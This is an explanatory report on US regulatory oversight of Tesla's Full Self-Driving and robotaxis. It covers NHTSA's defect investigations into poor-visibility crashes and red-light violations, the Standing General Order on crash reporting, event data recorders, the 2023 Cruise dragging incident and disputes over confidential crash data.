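None of these methods can prove that a car is safe. The Purdue team made 145 images with an added pedestrian. Even if the planner had responded correctly to every one, and the images were a fair sample of real streets, the failure rate could still be as high as about 2%, at the usual 95% confidence level. An inspector also cannot infer safety from a list of sensible-looking features, because leaving out 2% of the variation in GTRS's internal values cut its driving score by a fifth. Salay and colleagues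 warned that such evidence may no longer hold after a manufacturer retrains its network, so engineers would have to identify the features again.

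## Two United States defect investigations of Tesla's Full Self-Driving

Tesla didn't need NHTSA's permission to release FSD and doesn't need it for updates. NHTSA has to investigate afterwards, using crash reports, complaints and whatever it can obtain from Tesla. Since October 2024 it has opened two investigations of FSD, one into crashes in poor visibility and the other into traffic violations such as running red lights. Both concern how the cars behaved on the road, but in many of its questions to Tesla, NHTSA assumes that the software has separate functions for perception, decision-making and warnings, which Tesla's driving network may not have.

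### How NHTSA can act without approving software

US carmakers themselves certify that their vehicles meet the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors, and how well a car protects people in a crash. None of these standards tests whether driving software stops at red lights.

Tesla's Cybercab, a robotaxi without a permanently attached steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, shows how much this leaves out. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial use in Austin, Texas, on September 3, 2026, and told NHTSA that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit the same day to examine the process and data behind the certification, including how far Tesla relied on deciding that some standards don't apply to such a car. That legal question arises from the missing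 controls. A robotaxi with a steering wheel, pedals and mirrors wouldn't raise it, even if its software drove through red lights.

For driving behaviour, NHTSA relies on its power to investigate defects. Its Office of Defects Investigation begins with a preliminary evaluation, in which it collects reports and sends the maker written questions. If the problem still looks serious, it moves to an engineering analysis. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains that this step is required before NHTSA can seek a recall. NHTSA can close the case at either stage. In a recall, the maker must notify owners and fix the fault for free. Tesla can often make the fix with a wireless software update.

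Tesla must answer NHTSA's questions or face penalties. *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA's letter to the company, puts these at up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. A single violation penalized at the full daily rate would take almost 14 years to reach that maximum.

NHTSA may investigate again after a recall. After Tesla recalled cars to reduce misuse of Autopilot, its less advanced driver assistance system, the agency opened a new investigation because the remedy appeared insufficient, according to IoT World Today's *NHTSA Investigates Tesla Crashes in Low Visibility Conditions*.

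Under US law, a vehicle can be defective because of how it performs, as well as because a part was badly designed or built. In a 1975 case about wheels on General Motors trucks, a federal appeals court held that the government can establish a defect by showing a significant number of failures in normal use, including foreseeable misuse. It doesn't have to identify the engineering fault behind them. This helps NHTSA with trained networks, because a network's weights may sometimes send the car through a red light even though no line of code is wrong. NHTSA needs to show that the cars do something dangerous often enough to matter. An explanation from inside the network would strengthen its case but isn't necessary.

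### Crashes in glare, fog and dust

NHTSA opened its first investigation of FSD, PE24031, on October 17, 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. On March 18, 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002. According to its *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the investigation then covered about 3.2 million vehicles, and the agency had identified nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA also planned to analyse six more recent incidents.

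The fatal crash happened on November 28, 2023, about a month before Tesla began rolling out version 12, so the car was probably still planning its path with hand-written code. It is therefore evidence about Tesla's cameras and warnings, but only weak evidence about the switch to a single network.

FSD relies on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it developed what NHTSA calls a degradation detection system, which is meant to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and alert the driver. NHTSA doubts that it works, because in the crashes it reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or didn't alert the driver until immediately before the crash.

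Late alerts are of little use at speed. Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) towards a stationary vehicle. The driver needs 1.5 seconds to react to an alert and then brakes at 6 m/s². The distance the car needs is

$$30\times 1.5+\frac{30^2}{2\times 6}=45+75=120\text{ metres,}$$

so the alert has to come at least four seconds before the car would reach the obstacle. If it comes two seconds before, the driver has only 15 metres left for braking and hits the vehicle at about 97 km/h.

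Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar conditions, in which the system either failed to detect the degraded visibility or alerted the driver too late. In each of these, FSD had lost track of the vehicle in front or never detected it. The driving and the warning failed together, as a planner and a runtime check can when they share a sensor. This is especially dangerous because the car neither brakes nor warns the driver in time.

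The warning software appears to be a trained classifier, separate from the driving network. In its letter, NHTSA names two versions, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker", and asks about their training data and cutoff points. Choosing a cutoff is hard because bad visibility is rare. If visibility is degraded in one minute of driving out of 1,000, a classifier that catches 99% of those minutes and wrongly flags 1% of the clear ones will produce about ten false alarms for each correct one. With a stricter cutoff, the classifier would produce fewer false alarms but miss more real cases.

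In 2024 Tesla changed the colour of its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made these changes and for any studies of their effect on safety. False alarms may have annoyed drivers, but the changes also make correct alerts easier to miss.

### Tesla's estimate of three crashes in nine

Tesla began developing an update to the warning system on June 28, 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA and seven months after the crash. Tesla concluded from its own analysis that the update may have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it at the time.

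By implication, the other six crashes would have happened in much the same way. "May have affected" is a weaker claim than "would have prevented", because an alert that comes one second earlier can affect a crash without preventing it. Nine crashes are also too few for a reliable estimate, since even if they were a fair sample, three out of nine would be compatible with a true share anywhere between about 7% and 70%. In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had deployed the update or which cars had it, and it had doubts about both the original version and the updated one.

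Tesla also claimed in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation its cameras suffer in glare, according to NHTSA's closing summary of the preliminary evaluation (2026). NHTSA has asked for test results and a list of the cars that have the technology. Even if the claim is correct, it concerns only glare, and some of the crashes happened in fog or dust, which can block the light from a vehicle ahead before it reaches the camera.

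Nobody outside Tesla can work out how dangerous FSD is in these conditions. Tesla claims more than 10 billion miles for FSD, so nine crashes would be about one per 1.1 billion miles. But Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling had prevented it from identifying such crashes consistently, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. Cars also drove most of those miles in good visibility. If one mile in 1,000 involved serious glare, fog or dust, the rate would be one crash per 1.1 million such miles. In its July letter, NHTSA asks for mileage by month, driving mode and model, but not by visibility, so Tesla's answer won't show how many miles cars drove on FSD in poor visibility.

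NHTSA has narrowed the alleged defect during the investigation. *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described it as a failure to "fully detect or respond appropriately to" reduced visibility. NHTSA now defines it as a failure to detect the degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. Tesla would have to explain why a car kept going into a dust cloud under the first definition, but a sufficiently early warning might be enough under the second, even if the network drove no better in dust than before. The narrower claim is easier to prove, because an investigator can compare the time of the alert with the time of the crash. It also fits a driver assistance system, whose driver is supposed to take over. But it makes safety depend on drivers reacting in time, and NHTSA thinks the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known they needed to intervene.

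### The July 2026 questions

NHTSA's letter of July 2, 2026 contains 24 requests. Some make sense only if the software has separate functions that Tesla can measure individually, while others would apply to a car driven by any kind of program.

| What NHTSA asks for | What the question assumes about the software |
|---|---|
| The greatest distances at which the system detects and classifies objects, and its accuracy in measuring their speed, in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare | A detector that Tesla can test apart from the driving |
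| The time from when an obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it, and from detection until it alerts the driver | A recognisable moment of detection |
| The confidence level that triggers each alert | A numerical confidence and a cutoff |
| Training data and error counts for both versions of the Vision Failsafe | A separately trained classifier |
| For each crash, the speed at impact, the number of alerts and the time since the last one | Only that the car keeps records |
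| Mileage in each driving mode | Only that the car keeps records |
| What drivers may do with their hands while using FSD, and how this affects their reactions | Nothing |

The question about detection distances is routine for a modular system. According to Elluswamy, Tesla's network has no explicit detection step, but engineers can prompt it for a list of objects. Tesla could therefore report how far away a car is when it first appears in that list, but the network might begin to slow for the car before or after that point, or not at all.

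Measuring the car's behaviour would avoid this problem. Tesla could drive towards a stationary target in artificial fog and record where the car begins to slow. Engineers could also edit the vehicle ahead out of recorded images and find the distance at which removing it first changes the planned path. NHTSA allows such answers. If Tesla doesn't have the requested figures, it can provide comparable test data or, failing that, describe how it expects performance to differ from ideal conditions.

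The questions about timing are easier to answer if the Vision Failsafe is separate from the driving network, because the delays then add up as they do in a modular system. In the example above, suppose glare begins eight seconds before the car reaches the stationary vehicle. The driver needs four seconds, so the software has four seconds to recognise the glare and issue the alert. If the driver takes three seconds to react, perhaps because FSD has driven without trouble for an hour, the software has only 2.5 seconds. NHTSA also asks which conditions the system cannot recognise, but Tesla can answer this only for conditions it has thought to test.

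NHTSA also asks for Tesla's current definition of "regressions", a metric Tesla often uses in its internal documents, and for any earlier definitions. In software engineering, a regression usually means that something that worked in an older version fails in a newer one. The agency also wants comparisons between versions of the system, and tests in poor visibility from before and after Tesla moved to cameras alone.

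The definition of a regression matters because retraining a network can change its behaviour in any situation. Suppose a new version handles 100 recorded situations better than the old one and 40 worse. Tesla might count 40 regressions, or a net improvement of 60 and no regressions. If most of the 40 were in fog, the update would have made the car worse in the conditions that NHTSA is investigating.

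### The radar document

NHTSA also asks for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", which Tesla had submitted earlier in the investigation. The request covers emails, meeting notes, test records and an explanation of how the document relates to design changes. NHTSA considers the document relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of a camera-only system.

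Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla's 'Radar Saves Us' document in FSD crash probe* (2026) predicts that the document "almost certainly" contains Tesla's own evidence of hazards that radar detects and cameras miss. The prediction may be right, but the document's contents are not public and its title is weak evidence. If the document does contain such evidence, it would help NHTSA argue that Tesla knew of both the risk and a way to reduce it.

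Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has defended the removal of radar. In private messages that Electrek published, he argued that ordinary radar adds more noise than useful information, so cameras alone are safer than cameras with radar. He conceded that cameras with high-resolution radar would be better than cameras alone, but said that no such radar existed. Electrek replies that it did exist and is now common.

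Musk's argument about noise is stronger against using radar data in the driving decision than against using it for a separate warning. If the radar detects a vehicle ahead and the camera system detects none, the mismatch is a reason to alert the driver, even if the driving network never receives the radar data. Such a warning would sometimes be false, since ordinary radar can register a bridge or a metal sign as an obstacle, but it would still work when glare disabled the cameras.

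### What drivers were told

Several of NHTSA's requests concern the driver and would apply whatever software the car used. NHTSA asks which activities Tesla considers acceptable while FSD is on, how long drivers take to intervene, and what kinds of misuse Tesla considered when it developed the system. It also lists 15 public statements by Tesla and Musk, such as "FSD Supervised can drive in whiteout conditions", and requires Tesla to state whether each is accurate and whether it implies more capability than the system has.

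These statements are relevant to the defect because the driver decides when to use FSD. NHTSA's first letter suggested that drivers may not have realised that choosing suitable conditions was their responsibility. A driver who has read that FSD can handle a whiteout has less reason to take over in fog, so a warning that is adequate for a sceptical driver may come too late for that driver.

### Red lights and wrong lanes

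NHTSA opened the second investigation, PE25012, on October 7, 2025. It covers about 2.88 million vehicles and began with 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries but no deaths. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) divides most of the reports into the following types. The crash reports are those companies must file under NHTSA's standing order, and some reports belong in more than one row.

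| Alleged violation | Complaints | Crash reports | Media reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not stopping or waiting at a red light, or misreading it | 18 | 6 | 1 |
| Entering an oncoming lane, or trying to enter a road the wrong way | 18 | 2 | 2 |
| Going straight from a turn-only lane, or turning from a through lane | 6 | 4 | 1 |

By December 3, 2025, the total had risen to 80, made up of 62 complaints, 14 crash reports and 4 media reports, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025).

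Tesla can reply that drivers remain responsible for obeying traffic law. NHTSA accepts that they are legally responsible, but asks whether FSD's unexpected manoeuvres leave them able to supervise it. For example, a car approaching a red light at 50 km/h has to begin braking 32 metres before the line to stop comfortably, at 3 m/s². A driver who waits until that point to see whether FSD will brake, and then takes 1.5 seconds to react, has about 11 metres left. Stopping in that distance requires braking at 8.5 m/s², close to an emergency stop. The driver therefore has to either intervene before FSD has done anything wrong or accept very little margin.

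In at least some of the crashes, the car seems to have stopped at the red light and then set off before it changed. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² and the driver again takes 1.5 seconds to react, then brakes at 6 m/s², it will stop about 3 metres from where it set off. An attentive driver can therefore often prevent a crash, but a driver whose car has just stopped correctly has good reason to relax.

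NHTSA defines the alleged defect to include both the violation and the lack of an adequate warning beforehand. For each crash, it asks Tesla for a timeline that starts 30 seconds before the first violation. The timeline should include what the system perceived, whether this was accurate, whether it conflicted with the map, what the car displayed, what manoeuvre it planned and what the driver did. NHTSA also asks for the "failure mechanism".

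In a modular system, such a timeline would often show whether perception or planning had failed. If a single network recorded the light as red but planned a path through the junction, the timeline would show that the driving decision hadn't followed the readable output. If it recorded a red light as green, the cause would be harder to identify. The network might have misread the light and acted on the error, or something else in the scene might have influenced both the output and the path. For example, vehicles moving off in a neighbouring lane might mislead FSD, as a car ahead affected the traffic-light score in Motzkus and Bernhard's tests, but no public evidence shows that this happens in FSD.

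The investigation also covers road signs. In *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, Lambert (2026) reported on a fatal crash in Buena Vista, New Jersey, in which Tesla's data confirmed that a driver assistance system was on. Lambert's headline calls the system "Full Self-Driving/Autopilot", so the crash may not have involved FSD.

### The intersection in Joppa

Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland. After coordinating with the Maryland Transportation Authority and the State Police, NHTSA concluded that the problem might be repeatable. NHTSA understands that Tesla has since acted to address the issue there, but it doesn't describe what Tesla did.

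Repeatable failures are especially useful to investigators who can't interpret a neural network. Investigators can send the same car through the junction, with a trained driver ready to brake, and change one condition at a time. If the car fails only in the left lane, for example, it may be responding to the wrong signal. If it fails only in the late afternoon, glare is a likely cause. NHTSA asked Tesla to identify the software and map version involved in each incident, but if Tesla has since changed either one, investigators would also need working copies of the old versions to repeat the test.

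What the fix proves depends on what Tesla changed. If the map linked the lane to the wrong traffic light and Tesla corrected the entry, the network might be sound, but other junctions with the same kind of map error would remain dangerous. If Tesla instead added a special instruction for this location, the violations would stop there, but the network would respond to lights everywhere else as it did before. If Tesla retrained the network on recordings from Joppa, the network may have learned something general about confusing signals, or only to stop at this junction.

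Tesla can't distinguish between these possibilities from further successful drives through Joppa. If 300 cars meet a red light there and all stop, Tesla can be 95% confident that the failure rate at that junction is below 1%. But if the same weakness affects 300 junctions across the country, the other 299 may be as dangerous as before.

A better test would use junctions with a similar layout that Tesla had left out of the training data. If the new version makes fewer mistakes at Joppa but as many as before at the others, the fix works only at Joppa. Engineers could also remove the recognisable buildings and signs from the Joppa recordings but keep the traffic lights. If the network then plans to run the red light again, it had probably learned to recognise the place. Tesla would have to repeat these tests after later updates.

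A local fix can also make a defect harder to detect from outside. It corrects the car's behavior at the place that produced the most consistent reports, so complaints may fall much more than the risk does. NHTSA can partly guard against this by asking about the fix itself. Its December letter requires Tesla to describe each relevant software change, including the reason and expected effect, and to state whether it will file a recall and, if not, why.

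### Tesla's answers so far

Tesla's public replies are mostly requests for more time. In January 2026 it told NHTSA that a keyword search for reports of traffic violations had left 8,313 records to review by hand, at about 300 a day (NHTSA, *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01*, 2026). After that, it expected to process about ten incidents a week. It also said three large information requests in short succession were "unduly burdensome".

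The workload is plausible, but searching complaints is a poor way to find red-light violations because many drivers never complain. Elluswamy says Tesla's cars can already use small networks to detect particular scenes and save the recordings. Such a detector could look for cars that cross a stop line on red. It might still miss cases where the cameras misread the light, unless it compared the car's behaviour with something else, such as the movement of cross traffic.

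NHTSA granted the extensions and accepted some limits on the answers. In a memo of March 4, 2026, it gave Tesla until April 13 to describe its tests and software changes, and limited the description to versions called FSD (Supervised), which excludes the earlier beta versions. In a memo of March 20, it set dates for the crash timelines, with data due first and any further written explanations due by April 17. The case was still a preliminary evaluation at that point.

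In the visibility investigation, Tesla had to answer most of the July letter by August 12, 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) gave Tesla until September 23 to answer eight of the 24 requests, including those about the radar document, regressions and the individual crashes. NHTSA had not announced a recall in either investigation by the time of these filings.

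The substance of Tesla's answers is largely confidential. Tesla's *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024) asked NHTSA to keep the marked parts of the company's first response secret "in perpetuity". It argued that these parts explain how FSD works in reduced visibility and how Tesla investigates crashes, which would help competitors, and that "nefarious actors" could use the information to damage Tesla's brand. Tesla replied to a follow-up in 2025, and NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) recorded that the confidentiality request covered the entire response, so no public version existed. Bloomberg Law's *NHTSA Staff Sought Ride in Tesla Robotaxis in Austin Last Month* (2025) reported that the follow-up included questions about Tesla's robotaxi service in Austin.

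Tesla has a reasonable case for keeping design details confidential, but a weaker one for withholding the analysis behind its claim about three of the nine crashes. Outside researchers can't check that claim without knowing which three crashes Tesla meant and what it expected the update to change. Competitors could learn much of what the update changed anyway from a car that warns its driver earlier in fog. NHTSA can read the confidential material, so the secrecy affects the public more than the investigators.

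### Robotaxis in school zones

On September 23, 2026, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. The petitioner supplied three links to videos. Anyone can file such a petition, and NHTSA has to grant or deny it. On October 9, NHTSA opened a review of about 1,000 Model Y and Cybercab robotaxis, listing four incidents, none of them a crash (NHTSA, *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones*, 2026).

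Unlike the cars in the two FSD investigations, the cars in this case operate as automated driving systems, so Tesla can't rely on a supervising driver to correct the speed. Even a modest excess can prevent a car from stopping in time. With the same half-second delay and braking as in the earlier example of the pedestrian behind the van, a car at 20 mph stops in about 9.5 metres, but at 30 mph it needs about 18 metres and would hit a child who stepped out 15 metres ahead.

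Four incidents can't show how common the problem is. If each of the 1,000 cars passed through two active school zones a day, they would make 2,000 such trips daily, and nobody knows how many would be too fast. Tesla could find out without interpreting the network, by comparing the cars' recorded positions and speeds with the school zones' locations, speed limits and operating hours. NHTSA could request the same records to check the result. For zones where the limit applies only when lights are flashing, the comparison would also require camera recordings or the times the lights were on.

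Finding the cause would be harder. The cars might miss the signs, or read them but misjudge whether the zone is active. A network trained on human driving might also have learned to speed past schools because people often do. Even without knowing the cause, Tesla could add a runtime check that applies the school-zone limit from a map. The check would work only where the map and the zone's operating hours were correct, so NHTSA would have to test those as well as the cars.

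## Crash reporting in the United States and the Cruise case

NHTSA learned of some of the crashes in its two FSD investigations from reports that Tesla had to file. The agency's Standing General Order, issued in June 2021, requires companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving systems. A report describes what happened on the road, so a company can file one even if it can't explain why its network acted as it did. But NHTSA receives useful reports only if companies find out about their crashes and describe them fully.

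### Who must report, and how quickly

The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025, and runs until April 2028. As of May 2026, it required 106 carmakers, equipment makers and operators of driverless vehicles named by NHTSA to report a crash on a public road if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. The system counts as engaged even if the driver tried to switch it on during that period but the car blocked the attempt. A crash counts even if the car itself hit nothing, as long as its steering, braking or acceleration allegedly contributed.

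| Result of the crash | Driver assistance system | Automated driving system |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | No report | Within 5 days |
| Only property damage, probably above $1,000 | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
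| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | No report | By the 15th of the next month |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

These deadlines run from the day the company receives "notice" of the crash, which may be long after the crash. Notice can come from the car's data, a news story, a lawsuit or a customer's complaint. The company must report the crash even if it hasn't verified the facts.

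Until 2025, companies had one day to report the most serious crashes. In *Supporting Statements Part A*, NHTSA's justification for continuing the crash-reporting order, Roach (2026) explains that companies had to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. NHTSA expects about 9,100 initial reports a year, and most take about 15 minutes to review. If every report took that long, reviewing them would occupy little more than one full-time employee. The reports therefore help NHTSA choose which crashes to investigate, but they are not investigations.

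In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), NHTSA kept the order unchanged after a public consultation, though it plans to make the order a permanent regulation. It declined to require reports of near misses because of the extra work for companies. A car that runs a red light without hitting anything therefore produces no report, which helps explain why NHTSA had to rely mainly on complaints in its red-light investigation.

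### What the recorders in a car store

Almost all new cars in the United States have an event data recorder, which saves a short record of a crash, including the car's speed, brake and accelerator use, and airbag timing. The federal rule on these recorders long required five seconds of pre-crash data, with two speed readings per second. A car at 75 mph travels about 17 metres between such readings. In December 2024 NHTSA adopted a change to 20 seconds and ten readings per second, which would reduce the gap to about 3.4 metres.

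The recorder rule doesn't require any data on driver assistance, according to *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB investigates crashes and makes recommendations but can't regulate carmakers. It has asked NHTSA to amend the rule for new cars with Level 2 systems.

United Nations rules require some Level 3 systems to have a driving-mode recorder. It logs when the system switched on or off, asked the driver to take over, started an emergency manoeuvre or was overridden by the driver. It is mainly meant to establish whether the person or the system was driving.

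Recorded data can settle that question even without a dedicated recorder. In Texas, a Tesla hit a house and killed a 76-year-old woman. Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that the NTSB found the driver had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator all the way down. A system can count as engaged in a crash like this one under the Standing General Order, so a report that a system was "engaged" doesn't prove that it was controlling the car on impact.

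Two fatal crashes of Ford cars in early 2024 show how much investigators depend on what a carmaker chooses to record. Both cars were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free driver assistance system, and hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph. Ford's own recording modules showed that neither the driver nor the car had braked or steered in either crash. In the Philadelphia crash, investigators also had one forward camera image per second. In the San Antonio crash, the driving-mode data the car sent to Ford ended five and a half minutes before impact.

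Even complete recorder data wouldn't explain why a network produced a particular action. Suppose an end-to-end system hits the pedestrian who steps out from behind the van. The event data recorder might show a speed of 40 km/h and no braking until 0.3 seconds before impact, and the driving-mode recorder might show that the system was on and never issued a takeover request. Both records would be the same whether the network failed to detect her, predicted that she would wait, or responded too weakly. To test these explanations with edited images, investigators would need the camera recordings and the exact version of the network, which neither recorder is required to store.

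### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Cruise was GM's robotaxi company. On the evening of October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street, and the impact threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car in the next lane. The human driver fled. The Cruise car braked but hit her and stopped with her underneath it. It then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to about 7 mph before stopping again. She survived with serious injuries.

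Exponent, an engineering firm that Cruise hired, found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Moving out of traffic can be sensible after a minor side impact, but not with a person under the car. The car had also lost track of her, although a side camera still showed part of her legs.

Cruise met several regulators on October 3. By then more than 100 of its employees knew about the dragging, according to an investigation by Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise also hired. Cruise's staff played a video of the crash in some of these meetings but didn't mention the dragging. The law firm found that the staff had intended the full video to show the dragging, but that poor internet connections had probably kept some officials from seeing it clearly. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it had seen footage only up to the first stop and had learned of the second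 movement from another agency. It received the full video on October 13.

On October 24 the department suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Cruise stopped driverless operations across the country two days later.

In November Cruise recalled 950 cars to change their collision detection software so that a car would stay still after a similar crash. It estimated that without the change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Test driving alone would probably not have revealed such a rare fault.

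A year later, Cruise faced federal penalties for leaving the dragging out of its first two reports to NHTSA under the Standing General Order. In September 2024 it agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and to report more about its operations. In November it admitted to the Justice Department that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business the following month. Losing the permits had hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. California could suspend them at once because driverless cars need the state's permission to operate there, while NHTSA issues no such permits.

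The opacity of neural networks had little to do with this. Cruise had recordings of the whole event, and its engineers could trace the second movement to a particular part of the software. Regulators were missing a fact that many people at the company already knew. A company can report that its car moved 20 feet with a person underneath it without interpreting a neural network, so it can't excuse such an omission by saying that its system is a black box.

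If an end-to-end network had made the same decision, Cruise could have reported the dragging just as fully but might not have been able to explain why the car pulled over. Regulators could still have suspended the permits based on the car's behaviour. The problem would have been harder to fix, because Cruise would have had to retrain the network and test whether the behaviour had gone, or add a runtime check that kept the car still after a collision.

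The two problems need different remedies. A rule requiring companies to hand over the complete recording, including the period after the first impact, would probably have revealed the dragging to California, while interpretability research would not have. But such a rule would do little to explain a decision that the developer doesn't understand. Regulators who blame every gap in their knowledge on the complexity of AI may fail to ask for records that already exist.

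### Late and missing reports

NHTSA is also auditing whether Tesla reports its crashes on time (AQ25002). NHTSA's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), a letter to the company dated October 10, 2025, lists more than 100 reports that Tesla may have filed late. Many concern crashes that happened several months or more before Tesla reported them.

For each report, NHTSA asks when Tesla first received notice of the crash. If Tesla's systems failed to identify a crash for six months and Tesla then reported it within the deadline, it may have followed the order even though NHTSA heard late. If an employee knew of the crash earlier, the report was overdue. NHTSA also asks about computer outages and faults in the cars' communication modules, which may have delayed some of the data. It understands that Tesla discovered that some data sources weren't identifying crashes as intended and then began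 processing the "older data", and it asks whether Tesla has finished.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla didn't report a crash that killed four people, which a newspaper article had described. According to the article's headline, Tesla blamed a drunk driver. NHTSA also asks how Tesla treats complaints and lawsuits that its own data don't support. Under the order, a company can't ignore an allegation just because it hasn't verified it.

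None of this shows that Tesla hid crashes as Cruise hid the dragging. When a data connection breaks, the company may not know about the crash either. In the visibility investigation, the possible under-reporting came instead from limitations in Tesla's data and labelling. A company may know that a crash happened without recognising it as one that NHTSA is asking about.

Other carmakers probably miss more crashes than Tesla does. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash nearly two weeks later from an online forum post, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. Its cars sent data to Ford, but the data didn't show whether an airbag had deployed. Consumer Reports (2026) criticises the order for letting companies avoid reporting crashes by not collecting the relevant data. It proposes that any company with the technical ability to monitor its cars be required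 to identify crashes. The NTSB recommends that new Level 2 cars automatically notify their makers of crashes that the order covers.

In response to criticism of the definition, NHTSA said that notice already includes information from any source. That is correct, but it doesn't help when no information reaches the company. The NTSB's proposal would address this problem directly, though carmakers would have to pay for the connection and drivers would have to accept that their cars send crash data.

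### What companies may withhold from the public

NHTSA publishes the reports every month. Companies may claim that three fields contain confidential business information: the software version, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written narrative of the crash. NHTSA still receives the full text and may reject a claim, but it hides the information from the public in the meantime. Companies must bracket the passages of the narrative they want to hide.

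*Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* (Lambert, 2026) reports that Tesla withholds all three fields in nearly all of its driver assistance reports, including 99.9% of the narratives. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none of theirs. Lambert has been matching Tesla's reports to news stories using the remaining fields, such as the city, the vehicle, its speed and the time of the crash.

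This work and similar reporting identified several fatal crashes in autumn 2026. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) described two in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes. In October, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) reported a crash in New Jersey in which a Tesla crossed the median and killed a man. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more.

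These matches show that Tesla disclosed the crashes to NHTSA, but they can't show that the software caused the deaths. Because Tesla withholds the version name, readers often can't tell whether a car was using Autopilot or FSD, let alone whether a single end-to-end network was driving. Outside researchers therefore can't use the reports to compare crashes before and after Tesla changed its design.

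In December 2025, Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its answers confidential in an investigation of Model Y door handles. It made the same arguments about competitors and damage to its brand as in the visibility investigation, and also argued that vehicle identification numbers could identify customers. Tesla relied on a Supreme Court decision that protects commercial information if a company keeps it private and the government receives it under an assurance of privacy.

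These arguments are stronger for engineering documents than for crash reports. NHTSA removes personal information before publication, and it has told companies that it does not promise to keep fields other than the three private. A software version's name reveals little to a competitor, since release notes with version numbers are public. A single answer about whether the car was within its operational design domain also reveals little, although a series of such answers might show where Tesla expects its software to work.

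Deciding whether to disclose the crash narrative is hardest, because it might describe what the software detected or how Tesla reconstructed the crash. A company could redact those sentences and still disclose that the car crossed a median. Consumer Reports accepts that some technical details deserve protection but argues for a heavy presumption of transparency about crashes on public roads.

Tesla's robotaxi reports suggest that a crash narrative can be useful without revealing trade secrets. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces one from September 2026. It describes a car that drove over a pothole near a work zone in Dallas at about 29 mph with two riders, one of whom reportedly sought medical care. A reader can understand what happened from these details, which would hardly help a competitor improve its software.

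A better argument for some secrecy is that companies must file within five days, partly on the basis of unverified allegations, so an early narrative may be wrong or unfair to a driver. A company that detects most of its crashes will also attract more bad publicity than one that misses them. Publishing the narrative after a short delay, with unverified claims labeled, would deal with much of the problem of early errors. The difference in detection is a reason to be careful with crash counts.

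### Why counts can't rank companies

From July 2021 to December 2025, Tesla filed 2,439 driver assistance crash reports, about 85% of the total, according to the NTSB. Ford filed 35. These figures can't show that Tesla's system is more dangerous than Ford's, because Tesla learned of 83% of its reported crashes from data sent by the cars, while Ford learned of at most two that way.

An invented example shows how mileage and detection can reverse a ranking:

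| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Miles driven with the system on | 1 billion | 100 million |
| Crashes that meet the reporting criteria | 100 | 20 |
| Share of these that the company learns about | 95% | 20% |
| Reports filed | 95 | 4 |
| Reports per 100 million miles | 9.5 | 4 |
| Actual crashes per 100 million miles | 10 | 20 |

Company A's cars crash half as often per mile, but it files 24 times as many reports and still looks more than twice as dangerous after an adjustment for mileage. NHTSA can't even adjust the reports for mileage, because the order doesn't require companies to provide it. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism that isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and it asks for mileage only when it investigates a company.

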